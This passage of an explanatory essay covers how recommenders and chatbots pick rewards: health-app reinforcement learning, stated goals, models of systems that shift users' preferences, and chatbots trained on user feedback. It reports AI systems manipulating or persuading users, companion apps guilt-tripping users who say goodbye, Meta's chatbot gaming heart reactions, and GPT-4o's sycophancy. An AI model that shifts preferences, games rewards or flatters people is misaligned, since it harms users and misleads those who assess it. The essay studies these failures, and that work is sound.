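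Average effort rose from 5.48 to 5.88 over the study under the policy that looked ahead, but fell from 5.45 to 5.11 under the one that added similarity. These changes are small, since individual ratings had a standard deviation of nearly 3, and the researchers estimated only a 39% probability that more complex policies raised effort more. Looking ahead may have helped in the later sessions, particularly for people who found the tasks worthwhile. The extra personalisation seems not to have helped and may have done harm.

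Effort is also a distant proxy for quitting. Someone could work hard on a ranked list of reasons for quitting and smoke just as much. The study's main outcomes were effort and motivation, not quitting. Because smokers reported their own effort, a coach could raise its reward by making them feel obliged to give a high number.

*Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies* (2025), a later study by the same researchers, looked at which task to suggest. It gave 542 smokers random tasks and trained a model on the results. The model was meant to build the skills and knowledge that health experts consider important, while accounting for how little effort people put into tasks they think are useless. For example, smokers may not see exercise as a way to quit, although it can make quitting easier.

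In simulations fitted to the study's data, accounting for what each smoker had already learned improved results by up to 22%, and also accounting for which tasks they believed in added another 13%. Short exercises meant to change those beliefs did so, but probably too little to be worth a session. It was better to start from what people already found useful. The simulated gains still need to be tested with real smokers.

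### Which policies learned offline?

| Project | How the policy learned | People | Length of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps, first trial | It didn't; suggestions were random | 37 | 6 weeks |
| HeartSteps, later trials | Online | 59, 60 and 79 | 6, 9 and 12 months |
| Oralytics | Online, with weekly updates | 79 | 70 days |
| PEARL | Online, with weekly updates | 3,403 in the learning group | 60 days |
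| Smoking coach, 2022 | Offline, from the first 516 people | 671 received messages | 5 sessions, a few days apart |
| Smoking coach, 2025 | Offline, then tested in simulation | 542 | 5 sessions over at least 9 days |

Only the smoking studies fit the strict definition of offline reinforcement learning, and only one of them tested the resulting policies on people. The online systems, which update their policies while people are using them, also rely on old logs. HeartSteps set its starting estimates using data from its first trial, and PEARL's weekly updates reweighted past data with the same ratio of probabilities that YouTube used. Gazi, Guo and colleagues describe the usual pattern as a cycle of online learning during each trial and offline analysis before the next.

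Old logs can be a poor guide when the next group has different routines. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, built simulated users to test HeartSteps algorithms in advance. Cardiac patients in Seattle had walked most around midday. Overweight adults in Southern California, recruited after the pandemic began, walked most in the early morning and late afternoon. A policy tuned to the first group might have sent the second its best suggestions at the wrong time of day. Online learning can correct this, but it bothers people while it learns.

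HeartSteps suggestions lost much of their effect within six weeks. PEARL's advantage over no messages was smaller in the second month but still present. PEARL was still sending a message every day then, so it can't show whether anyone would have kept walking once the messages stopped. Dana would want to know that before relying on an app to get her to bed.

### Queues and written requests

Video services also collect something like stated goals. When Dana adds a documentary to her watchlist, she is saying she would like to watch it later. Anwar and colleagues cite a study by Milkman and colleagues that compared the order in which customers of Quickflix, a DVD rental service, rented and returned films. The films people queued differed from the ones they got round to watching. If Dana never gets round to the documentary, an app that treats her watchlist as the goal will keep recommending it,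 while one that learns from her viewing will treat it as something she never wanted.

Some social media apps now let people type what they want to see. Dana could write "cooking and science, nothing loud after ten". This is more informative than a click because it can cover things that aren't on the screen and times in the future. The app could use the request as a reward by having a language model score how well each video fits it, then maximising that score instead of minutes watched. Or it could keep maximising minutes and use the request to help predict what Dana will watch. Both versions would have a text box, so they would look the same from the outside.

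Maximising minutes watched and maximising fit with a user's request could lead to very different results. Suppose Dana writes her request and then, at 11:40, watches every loud clip the app shows her. An app that maximises minutes will learn that her request predicts her behaviour poorly and give it less and less weight. An app that maximises fit will keep following it. A fair test would give the text box to a random group of users and compare their bedtimes, or how many evenings they regret, with those of users who don't have it. Counting how many people type something would show only that they wanted to be heard, not whether the text box helped them.

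### How hard is it to steer a feed by behaviour?

Without a text box, Dana can still try to train the app by ignoring what she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how far ahead a person has to think for this to be worthwhile. As in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a deliberate self decides whether to start on a recommendation, and an impulsive self decides how long to stay. The app has information about how different types of user behave, infers the user's probable type, and recommends whatever will hold that type longest.

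Suppose the app offers either comedy clips, which are worth 8 to Dana each time, or cookery programmes, which are worth 10. The clips hold her for 20 minutes and the cookery for 10, so by default the app recommends clips. If she accepts them, she gets 8 every time. If she refuses, she gets nothing the first time, but the app learns what type she is and offers cookery from then on. With a discount factor of γ for her own future, refusing is better when

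γ × 10 ÷ (1 − γ) > 8 ÷ (1 − γ)

which means that γ must be above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon of 1 ÷ (1 − γ), so Dana has to care about more than five recommendations ahead. In general, the horizon must exceed

value of the better item ÷ (value of the better item − value of the tempting one)

She would need a horizon of only 1.25 if the clips were worth 2 to her, but 20 if they were worth 9.5. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. She then loses little each time, but she keeps losing because an impatient user gives the app no reason to change. The formula applies when people like Dana are too few to change what the app shows by default. If there are enough of them, steering is easier.

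Shirali then adds a button that a user can press, with some effort, to tell the app she isn't interested. Suppose that effort lowers Dana's payoff by 1. If she presses the button, she can still watch the clips just under half of the times the app offers them, and the app will learn that she isn't interested. Her payoff from the first step is then about 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3 instead of 0, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5.

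The model probably makes steering look easier than it is. It assumes that Dana knows what everything is worth to her and that the app interprets her correctly. It also shares the assumption that her deliberate self decides whether to start watching. Shirali's results are theorems, with no data from real users, but they explain why the button works even though the app is rewarded only for minutes watched. Dana also refuses about half the clips, so the app predicts more minutes from cookery. If she pressed the button and watched every clip anyway, the app would have no incentive to respond. A reward based on her stated goal would spare her this effort, because the app would already be optimising for what she asked.

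### Should an app hold people to their goals?

Stated goals can be poor targets for several reasons. "Sleep better" is too vague to measure, so whoever picks the measure decides part of what it means. Dana may have chosen an eleven o'clock bedtime because that is when her sister goes to bed. She may be describing the person she would like to be, as people do when they queue up long documentaries. A goal she set in January may no longer suit her in June if her new job starts at noon.

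Ambitious goals can also backfire. Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, point to growing evidence that fixed step goals discourage some people, who then walk no more than before or even less. They compared a constant goal of 10,000 steps a day with goals that an algorithm adjusted to each person's record. Liao and colleagues explain that, at the end of each week, the system estimated how the person responded to goals and set the next seven daily goals to make that person's lowest daily step count as high as possible. This protects people on their worst days, when a goal of 10,000 steps would only remind them that they had failed. For Dana, the equivalent might be 11:30 this week and 11:15 the next.

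The paternalism objection is that an app shouldn't overrule what an adult wants now, even to serve a goal she set on Sunday. It is most convincing when the goal isn't really hers. PEARL rewarded its algorithm for extra steps from everyone, and the 2025 smoking coach targeted skills that experts had chosen. Those may be good aims, and the participants had volunteered, but it would be an exaggeration to call these aims the users' own. The objection is weaker if Dana chose the goal, knows how the app measures it, and can change it.

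If Dana can cancel her goal with one tap at 11:40, it will probably fail on the nights she needs it, but if she can't cancel it at all, she is stuck with it even after she changes her mind. The time limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues offer a workable compromise, because any change took effect only the next day. Under that rule, Dana could cancel at 11:40, but the goal would still apply that night. The app might also allow a few same-night exceptions a month without asking why, because some late nights are worth it.

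An app could also use the timing of a user's changes to her goal to judge how much she means them. If she loosens the goal only late at night and restores it every morning, the late changes are probably lapses. If she loosens it on a Saturday morning and leaves it alone for a month, she has probably changed her mind, and the app should accept that and not try to dissuade her. It should also ask her every few weeks whether the goal still suits her, and let it expire if she doesn't answer, so that it doesn't hold her to preferences she no longer has.

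Aspirations need a gentler test, because people can put off something they really want for months. The researcher who returned *Lawrence of Arabia* unwatched did eventually see it. If Dana goes to bed at eleven whenever she leaves her phone in the kitchen, that is good evidence that she wants to sleep and that the phone keeps her up. If she lies awake until one without the phone, the goal may be wrong for her, and a better reminder won't help.

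## When the system changes the preferences it is scored by

Dana could also give up her goal because of the app. After a winter of clips about successful night owls, she might decide that going to bed at one suits her, and say so sincerely when the app asks. Every proxy reward depends on what she does or says, so a system that changes what she wants also changes its own score. Its designers then have to decide whether to use her judgement from December or from March.

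### One person, several judges

Carroll and colleagues model this problem with what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It adds a mental state, θ, to the usual situation s and action a. The mental state covers anything about the person that affects how she judges the system's actions, such as her tastes, beliefs and mood. Each mental state has its own reward function, R(s, a; θ), so the same person can score the same action differently at different times. An action can change the situation, the mental state or both.

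In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them to him once makes him a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone for one step changes him back.

| Who judges the step | System leaves Bob alone | System shows him a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob originally wants the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. After he becomes one, he wants the system always to show it to him, so no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

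Suppose the system adds up Bob's judgements as he makes them, much as a recommender adds up clicks. The original Bob judges the first exposure and the converted Bob judges the rest. Over H steps, always showing him conspiracy theories earns

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

and leaving him alone earns 10 × H. With a horizon of two steps, converting him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. With three steps, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30, so influence pays from a horizon of three.

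A discount factor has a similar effect. If the system runs indefinitely, converting Bob increases its total discounted reward when γ is above 0.55. The news recommender from the first section, with a discount factor of 0.4, would not convert him, but the product recommender, with a discount factor of 0.9, would.

Even if these scores are right about how much Bob enjoys the content, they show that he is better off as a conspiracy theorist only if a point from him before the change is worth the same as a point afterwards. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence puts her in a more generous mood, in which she scores inaction at 25 and further influence at 20. She prefers inaction in both moods, yet a system that adds up her scores will keep influencing her, because 20 is more than the 5 she gives inaction in her original mood.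 An app that learned from star ratings could do the same if its influence turned strict raters into generous ones.

### When the same influence looks good

A table of scores identical to Bob's can also describe influence that many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. After exercising, she has more energy and scores nudges at 100, even for times when she would be tired.

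Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that uses only the model's numbers can do both. Breaking a habit and building one can also produce similar scores. If Dana objects to the playlist in the first week and is glad of it by the tenth, her scores follow the same pattern as those of someone who resisted an endless feed at first and now can't do without it. Designers need information from outside the scores to tell these cases apart.

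### When a longer horizon removes a bad incentive

Short horizons can do harm when the system recommends clickbait, even though they look safer in Bob's example. A misleading headline gets a click now but makes the reader trust the app less later. As an invented example, suppose a reader who trusts the app gives 3 points to clickbait and 2 to real news. One piece of clickbait permanently destroys her trust, and from then on she gives 0 to clickbait and 1 to news.

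An app that looks one item ahead shows clickbait, because 3 is more than 2. An app that looks ten items ahead would earn 3 + 9 × 1 = 12 by starting with clickbait and 10 × 2 = 20 by showing only news. It would earn 21 by showing nine news items and then clickbait, because the plan doesn't count losses after the last item. If it makes a new ten-item plan after every item, it never reaches the end of a plan and always shows news.

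The longer horizon works here because readers' loss of trust eventually lowers the reward. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) points out that the classical model of content selection ignores the possibility that dissatisfied users disengage. A system can't plan to avoid losing users if its model leaves that possibility out. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and the slow reversals described in the section on retention suggest that such losses are real.

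### Why long horizons favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about systems that add up people's judgements as they make them. It covers a simple world with a finite number of situations, no randomness and two mental states, old and new. A particular action causes the change, and the person can't change back. Write r̄ for the average reward per step over an endless run. If some policy π satisfies

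r̄(π, s′, θ_new) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_old) > ε

for some positive ε, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person. Here s′ is the situation just after the change, s₀ is the starting situation, and π₀ ranges over all the policies that never cause the change.

The theorem means that if the new self gives higher scores on average than the old self ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will create the new self. Causing the change takes a limited number of steps, so the system can lose only a limited amount of reward in the process. It then gains more than ε per step, which over enough steps exceeds any fixed loss. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the same reasoning explains why converting him is worthwhile from the third step.

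The theorem applies equally to good and bad influence. In the invented table of rewards for Dana, scores are higher without the habit if the reward is her later judgement, so a long horizon favours breaking it. If the reward is minutes watched, scores are higher with the habit, and a long horizon favours keeping it.

The length of the horizon affects influence in three ways:

- **It limits what the system can learn to do.** If a form of influence takes 20 steps, a system that looks 10 steps ahead can't discover it in training.
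- **It determines whether an early sacrifice pays.** Converting Bob costs more than it earns for two steps and pays from the third.
- **It determines which later costs count.** Clickbait looks good until the horizon includes the reader's loss of trust.

These effects can combine. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, leaving a person alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, like a novelty wearing off. Influencing her gives the higher total only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. An engineer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem at either and might wrongly assume that 10 was safe too.

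A system can optimise over a longer horizon than its engineers intended. In 2016 YouTube ranked videos by predicted watch time for the whole session. Such a system chooses one video at a time by picking the highest prediction, but that prediction includes watch time from later in the session, which depends on what the system recommends next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, and the company keeps retraining them on the results of its latest policy, the system ends up with the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. A company that ranks by predicted retention may therefore influence users over a long horizon without having chosen to.

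### What a longer horizon can do about habits

A longer horizon is useful for Dana when the reward eventually reflects the harm or benefit to her, as her own later judgement does. Return visits reflect this only if bad evenings eventually make her stop returning, and habit can keep her coming back anyway.

A longer horizon can also lead an app to build habits in its users. Suppose a notification at half past nine every night irritates people at first, so they watch 5 minutes less a night for two weeks. From the third week they open the app without thinking and watch 10 minutes more a night than they used to. An app that maximises watch time over one week would never send the notification. But the gain cancels the loss by the end of the third week, so an app that maximises watch time over any longer period would send it. Carroll and colleagues warn that extending the horizon to get rid of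 clickbait can let the system discover ways of creating addiction.

### Which self each proxy listens to

Besides choosing a horizon, designers choose which of a person's selves does the scoring. Three simple options are to count each step as the person judges it at the time, to count all the steps as she judges them at the end, or to count them as she would have judged them at the start:

current self: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

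final self: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ_H)

initial self: Σ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ₀)

If the system shows Bob ten conspiracy theories, the total reward is 800 when each step is scored by his preferences at that step, 1,000 when every step is scored by his preferences at the end, and −1,000 when every step is scored by his preferences at the start. Leaving him alone for ten steps scores 100 in all three cases.

**Clicks and the current self.** Carroll and colleagues say that recommenders using reinforcement learning on engagement correspond to the current self, since each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. Such a system has an incentive to make people easier to please. Their example is a variant of the kitchen game from the section on offline learning. The human cook cares about the team's score but also enjoys carrying plates. Doing a job makes the cook like it more, and each soup needs three onions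 but only one plate, so a cook who loves handling onions is pleased more often. A robot that maximises the cook's pleasure at each moment would block the plates until the cook switched to onions and grew to love handling them.

**Later surveys and the final self.** Carroll and colleagues match the final self to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers. They don't extend this to satisfaction surveys, but a survey in March about Dana's whole winter would work similarly. An app that asks every morning fits less well, because Dana may have changed a little each time she answers.

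The weakness of this option is that the system can earn its reward by persuading the person afterwards. Bob's original objection never counts, so the system is rewarded for converting him even with a horizon of one step. An experiment with real chatbots shows how user ratings can reward persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and more collaborative than people who heard the case against it did, and they reported more trust in AI.

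A company that chose between the two versions by these ratings would have kept the misleading one. The researchers had allowed the chatbots to lie, and telling them to give only accurate information made them much less able to promote conspiracies. Later corrections also reversed the effect on beliefs, so a survey that came after a correction might have given a different result. (The next section covers chatbots that learn to manipulate the people who rate them.)

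**Stated goals and the initial self.** Carroll and colleagues associate the initial self with systems that first learn what a person wants and then optimise for it. A goal that Dana sets on Sunday for the coming week plays a similar role, although this extension also goes beyond their paper. Optimising for the initial self protects the original Bob, but it can hold people to views they would otherwise outgrow, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns its reward from a patient who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it may keep encouraging those patterns after he would otherwise have started to question them.

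Checking every few weeks whether Dana's goal still suits her, as the previous section suggested, doesn't necessarily solve this, because an app that chooses what she sees between checks can affect her answer. For instance, it might show her videos about the virtues of early rising, and she may then renew a goal she would otherwise have dropped. The check is safer if the app gets no reward when she renews.

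Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences can even lead it to turn them into someone who hates the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. If he became one, he would dislike it. A system that serves Derek's original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there while his later self is miserable. Dana could have the same problem if she asked an app to make her someone who gets up at five to run.

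### Five other ways to count

Carroll and colleagues compare these three objectives with five others. The table gives the best first action under each objective, starting from the person's original state. The horizon is long for every objective except the myopic one, which by definition has a horizon of one step.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Clickbait or news | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
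| Real-time reward | The current self at each step | Convert him | News | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Convert him | News | Make him a poet |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leave him alone | Clickbait | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts | The selves the person would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Clickbait | Make him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current self, with no influence allowed | Leave him alone | News | Leave him alone |
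| Myopic reward | The current self, one step ahead | Leave him alone | Clickbait | Make him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Better by every self | Every self the person could become | Leave him alone | News | Leave him alone |

Diana's column would be the same as Bob's, so the objectives that protect Bob also leave her on the couch.

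The natural-shifts objective allows for ordinary changes in preference. If a new job would have led Dana to prefer later nights anyway, the app counts her new preference from the time she would have formed it. But it doesn't count improvements that only the app could bring about. It also requires someone to work out what Dana would want without the system, which could mean with a chronological feed, a random feed or no app at all.

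The constrained objective forbids any change in how preferences develop. With the ordinary feed as the baseline, the app couldn't help Dana lose her taste for late-night clips, even if she asked. The privileged objective would allow this if the designers decided that the preferences Dana has when she makes plans at noon should take priority. Kleinberg and colleagues openly make the same assumption about the long-run self, and it needs a justification from outside the model.

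The last objective in the table avoids choosing among selves. A policy π passes only if

expected reward of π, judged by θ ≥ expected reward of inaction, judged by θ

for every mental state θ the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues call this objective ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". It allows influence, but only when no possible self loses by it.

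Doing nothing always passes, and it may be the only policy that does. The original Bob scores any exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10, so his objection is enough to rule out conversion. Tired Diana's objection rules out nudges in the same way. The more a person's selves disagree, the less the system is allowed to do, and such disagreement is common in people with bad habits.

### Could breaking a habit pass?

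In this test each self judges the whole plan, including the parts when her preferences would be different. So the playlist can pass even if Dana with a strong habit dislikes the first week. Suppose inaction means her ordinary feed, which she scores at 0 with either habit. With a weak habit she gives ten weeks of the wind-down playlist 25 points, as in the earlier table. With a strong habit she gives the first week −2 and each later week 1, for a total of 7. Both totals are above 0, so the playlist passes.

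If instead she scored every week of wind-down at −1 while her habit was strong, the total would be −10, and the playlist would fail however much her later self gained. The time-limit experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that many people are closer to the first case, since most of those who could set limits kept them. But the frequent overrides show that some evening selves objected.

Making the playlist optional would help. If Dana can skip it with one tap, her strong-habit self loses almost nothing on nights she doesn't want it. Under a strict reading of the test, the playlist would still fail if it annoyed her for even a moment and gave her nothing in return, so a practical version would have to tolerate small losses.

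The result also depends on what counts as inaction. Carroll and colleagues mean a world where the system doesn't exist, so the ordinary feed has to pass the test too. If Dana with a weak habit would rather have no app than ten weeks of clickable videos, the feed fails. A company that tested only its habit-breaking feature would be assuming, without checking, that the existing feed is harmless.

Another approach is to judge how a preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI system should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which designers may want to ignore. It notes that telling them apart requires understanding the mechanism behind the change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose keeping changes in people's values "reflectively endorsed" and "epistemically grounded", with limits on manipulation. They point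 out that public health services already treat a taste for smoking as a legitimate target for change.

These standards can distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, because Diana could know exactly what the trainer is doing and still agree to it, while Bob's conversion depends on false beliefs. A playlist that Dana chose would also rank above a feed that made her bored with everything else. But a log isn't enough to apply these standards, because it shows that Dana now watches different videos, not how she came to prefer them.

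### How much influence do real systems have?

Ideally, a company would find out how a new policy changes people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this from ordinary logs. They train a network to infer a person's current preferences from what she saw and chose, and to predict how those preferences will change. The network can then simulate how her preferences would develop under a policy she has never encountered.

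The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the feed to offer. They trained the network on 7,500 sequences of ten choices each. The network predicted the users' preferences almost as well as a method given the true rules for how those preferences change.

They then trained a recommender with two extra terms in its reward. As well as scoring each item by the person's current preferences, the reward scored it by her initial preferences and by the preferences she would have developed with a random feed, which they used to represent having no recommender. Each figure below is a total over ten steps.

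| Policy | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning achieved the highest engagement by shifting people's tastes towards ones that made their choices more predictable. The content it showed them had slightly negative value when measured by their original preferences. The extra terms cut engagement by about 30% but kept people's tastes much closer to what they would otherwise have been.

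The penalised policy learned to maximise the sum, so its top score is expected. The researchers also designed the simulation to reward policies that shift tastes. When they used the trained network instead of the true rules to evaluate the policies, the ranking was correct, but the estimated sum for ordinary reinforcement learning was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A company working with real users would have no true figure for comparison. It would also have to assume a rule for how preferences produce choices, and the section on clicks showed that such a rule can be badly misleading.

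The best evidence of effects on real people comes from studies of persuasion by chatbots. A single conversation can have a large effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Some effects also last. According to *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but didn't make them more confident. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI being this persuasive outside studies.

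Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's minds during ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used the normal version. At the end, one of these other groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

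The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts correspond to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect on votes runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so that effect could be zero.

Covert persuasion was weak partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity doesn't fully explain the weak result, because the estimated effect on people who did hear the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

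People who used the covert version were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A system that learned from retention might therefore learn to avoid this kind of persuasion, as it might learn to avoid clickbait. The evidence for this is limited, because the researchers paid people to use the chatbot and the two groups sent about the same number of messages.

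An earlier part of the experiment is closer to Dana's situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to a randomly chosen group and a balanced view to the rest. The favourable version improved attitudes to social media by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a system can make people think better of the kind of product it belongs to, at least when it discusses that product with them directly.

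The 1-point figure is a poor guide to the effect of video feeds. A recommender can learn what works on each person, whereas the chatbot followed a fixed instruction. The chatbot also had to wait for an opening, while Dana's app chooses everything she sees there. And a feed can strengthen a habit by repetition without changing any of her opinions. The closest measurements come from the earlier experiments that paid people to cut down, which show that habits can shift meaningfully within weeks. But those experiments measure the effect of using a product less, and a policy that learned to strengthen a habit could have a larger or smaller effect.

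## Chatbots trained on user feedback

Many commercial chatbots learn from their users' reactions, unlike the chatbot in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. A company that runs a commercial chatbot has a log much like a video app's, with conversations in place of clips.

Suppose Dana argues with her sister and tells a chatbot about it late at night. The chatbot can say that she was right and ask what else her sister has done, or it can ask how her sister might have seen things and suggest that Dana sleep on it. The conversation so far is the state and the reply is the action, and the company again has to choose a reward.

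### From reactions to replies

Engineers first give each logged reply a label, such as 1 if the user gave it a thumbs-up and 0 if not. They then train a reward model, which estimates

R(x, y) = probability that the label is 1, given conversation x and reply y

Like the models that predict survey answers, the reward model predicts feedback for the many users who don't give any. The simplest way to use it is best-of-N selection, where the chatbot drafts N replies and the user sees the one with the highest R. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring replies more often. Engineers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, for the same reason that conservative Q-learning penalises rare actions.

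The choice of label affects how the advice to sleep on it would score.

| Signal in the log | What counts as success | Probable score for "sleep on it" |
|---|---|---|
| Message count | The user writes again | Low, because Dana says good night |
| Retry button | The user doesn't ask for a different reply | High, unless she wanted to hear that she was right |
| Thumbs-up or heart | The user reacts | Depends on her mood at 11:40 |
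| Return visit | The user comes back days later | Unclear, since one reply has little effect on this |

### Rewarding longer conversations

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe an early system at Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They tried three labels for training a reward model: whether the user kept writing, whether the user asked for a new version of the reply, and how many stars the user gave. The system generated several drafts of each reply and used the one the reward model scored highest.

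In live tests, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. The gains grew with more data. With 24 million logged replies, even a small reward model made conversations about 50% longer. The chatbot was weak by today's standards, so the method's effect might be larger or smaller now.

Irvine and colleagues assume that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating. That is reasonable for entertainment, but their simplest labelling method counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure. If a user ends a conversation because the chatbot gave them good advice to go to bed, the system learns to avoid the reply that helped them.

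A chatbot could raise this reward by making it harder for users to leave. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty. These messages significantly increased engagement. The audit doesn't establish that the apps learned them from a reward, but a point for each further message would encourage a system to learn them.

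### Hearts at Meta

Meta trained a chatbot on "love" reactions, a signal that seems closer to satisfaction. Users of its assistant can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of replies get one. They trained a reward model on a million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough positive examples to learn from.

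They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The last column shows reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way its designers didn't intend. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so replies with "bye" were twice as likely as other replies to have a heart in the training data. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had typed something unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

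Rewarding a chatbot for message count, Chai's measure, would train it to keep Dana talking, while Meta's reward for heart reactions trained a chatbot to say goodbye. At 11:40 p.m. the Meta chatbot might suit her better, but only by accident, because it would say goodbye just as readily at noon, when she had a question.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. If the share of replies a new user gave hearts to on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. People who already like chatbots probably both give more hearts and come back more, so the correlation doesn't show that hearts cause people to return. Even if they did, the 28% rise in hearts, from 0.1% of replies to 0.128%, would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02% at the reported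 rate.

The reward model predicted hearts very well. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't trained on hearts. But it was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals. The training mainly made the chatbot more cheerful. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users can easily mistake a cheerful answer for a good one.

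Han and colleagues found that lowering the weight on hearts limited the reward hacking, and they suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. The second change should stop needless goodbyes, but it would do less to prevent replies that flatter Dana if the people who judge helpfulness also like flattery.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with users or flatters them more than is warranted. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

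The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much the new reward contributed to the problem.

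The failure of OpenAI's pre-release tests is better documented. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI gave the users' response more weight and released the model. OpenAI judged the user trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also used as a reward in training, so a good result was weak evidence that the model was better for people.

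In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when metrics look good.

### Treating vulnerable users differently

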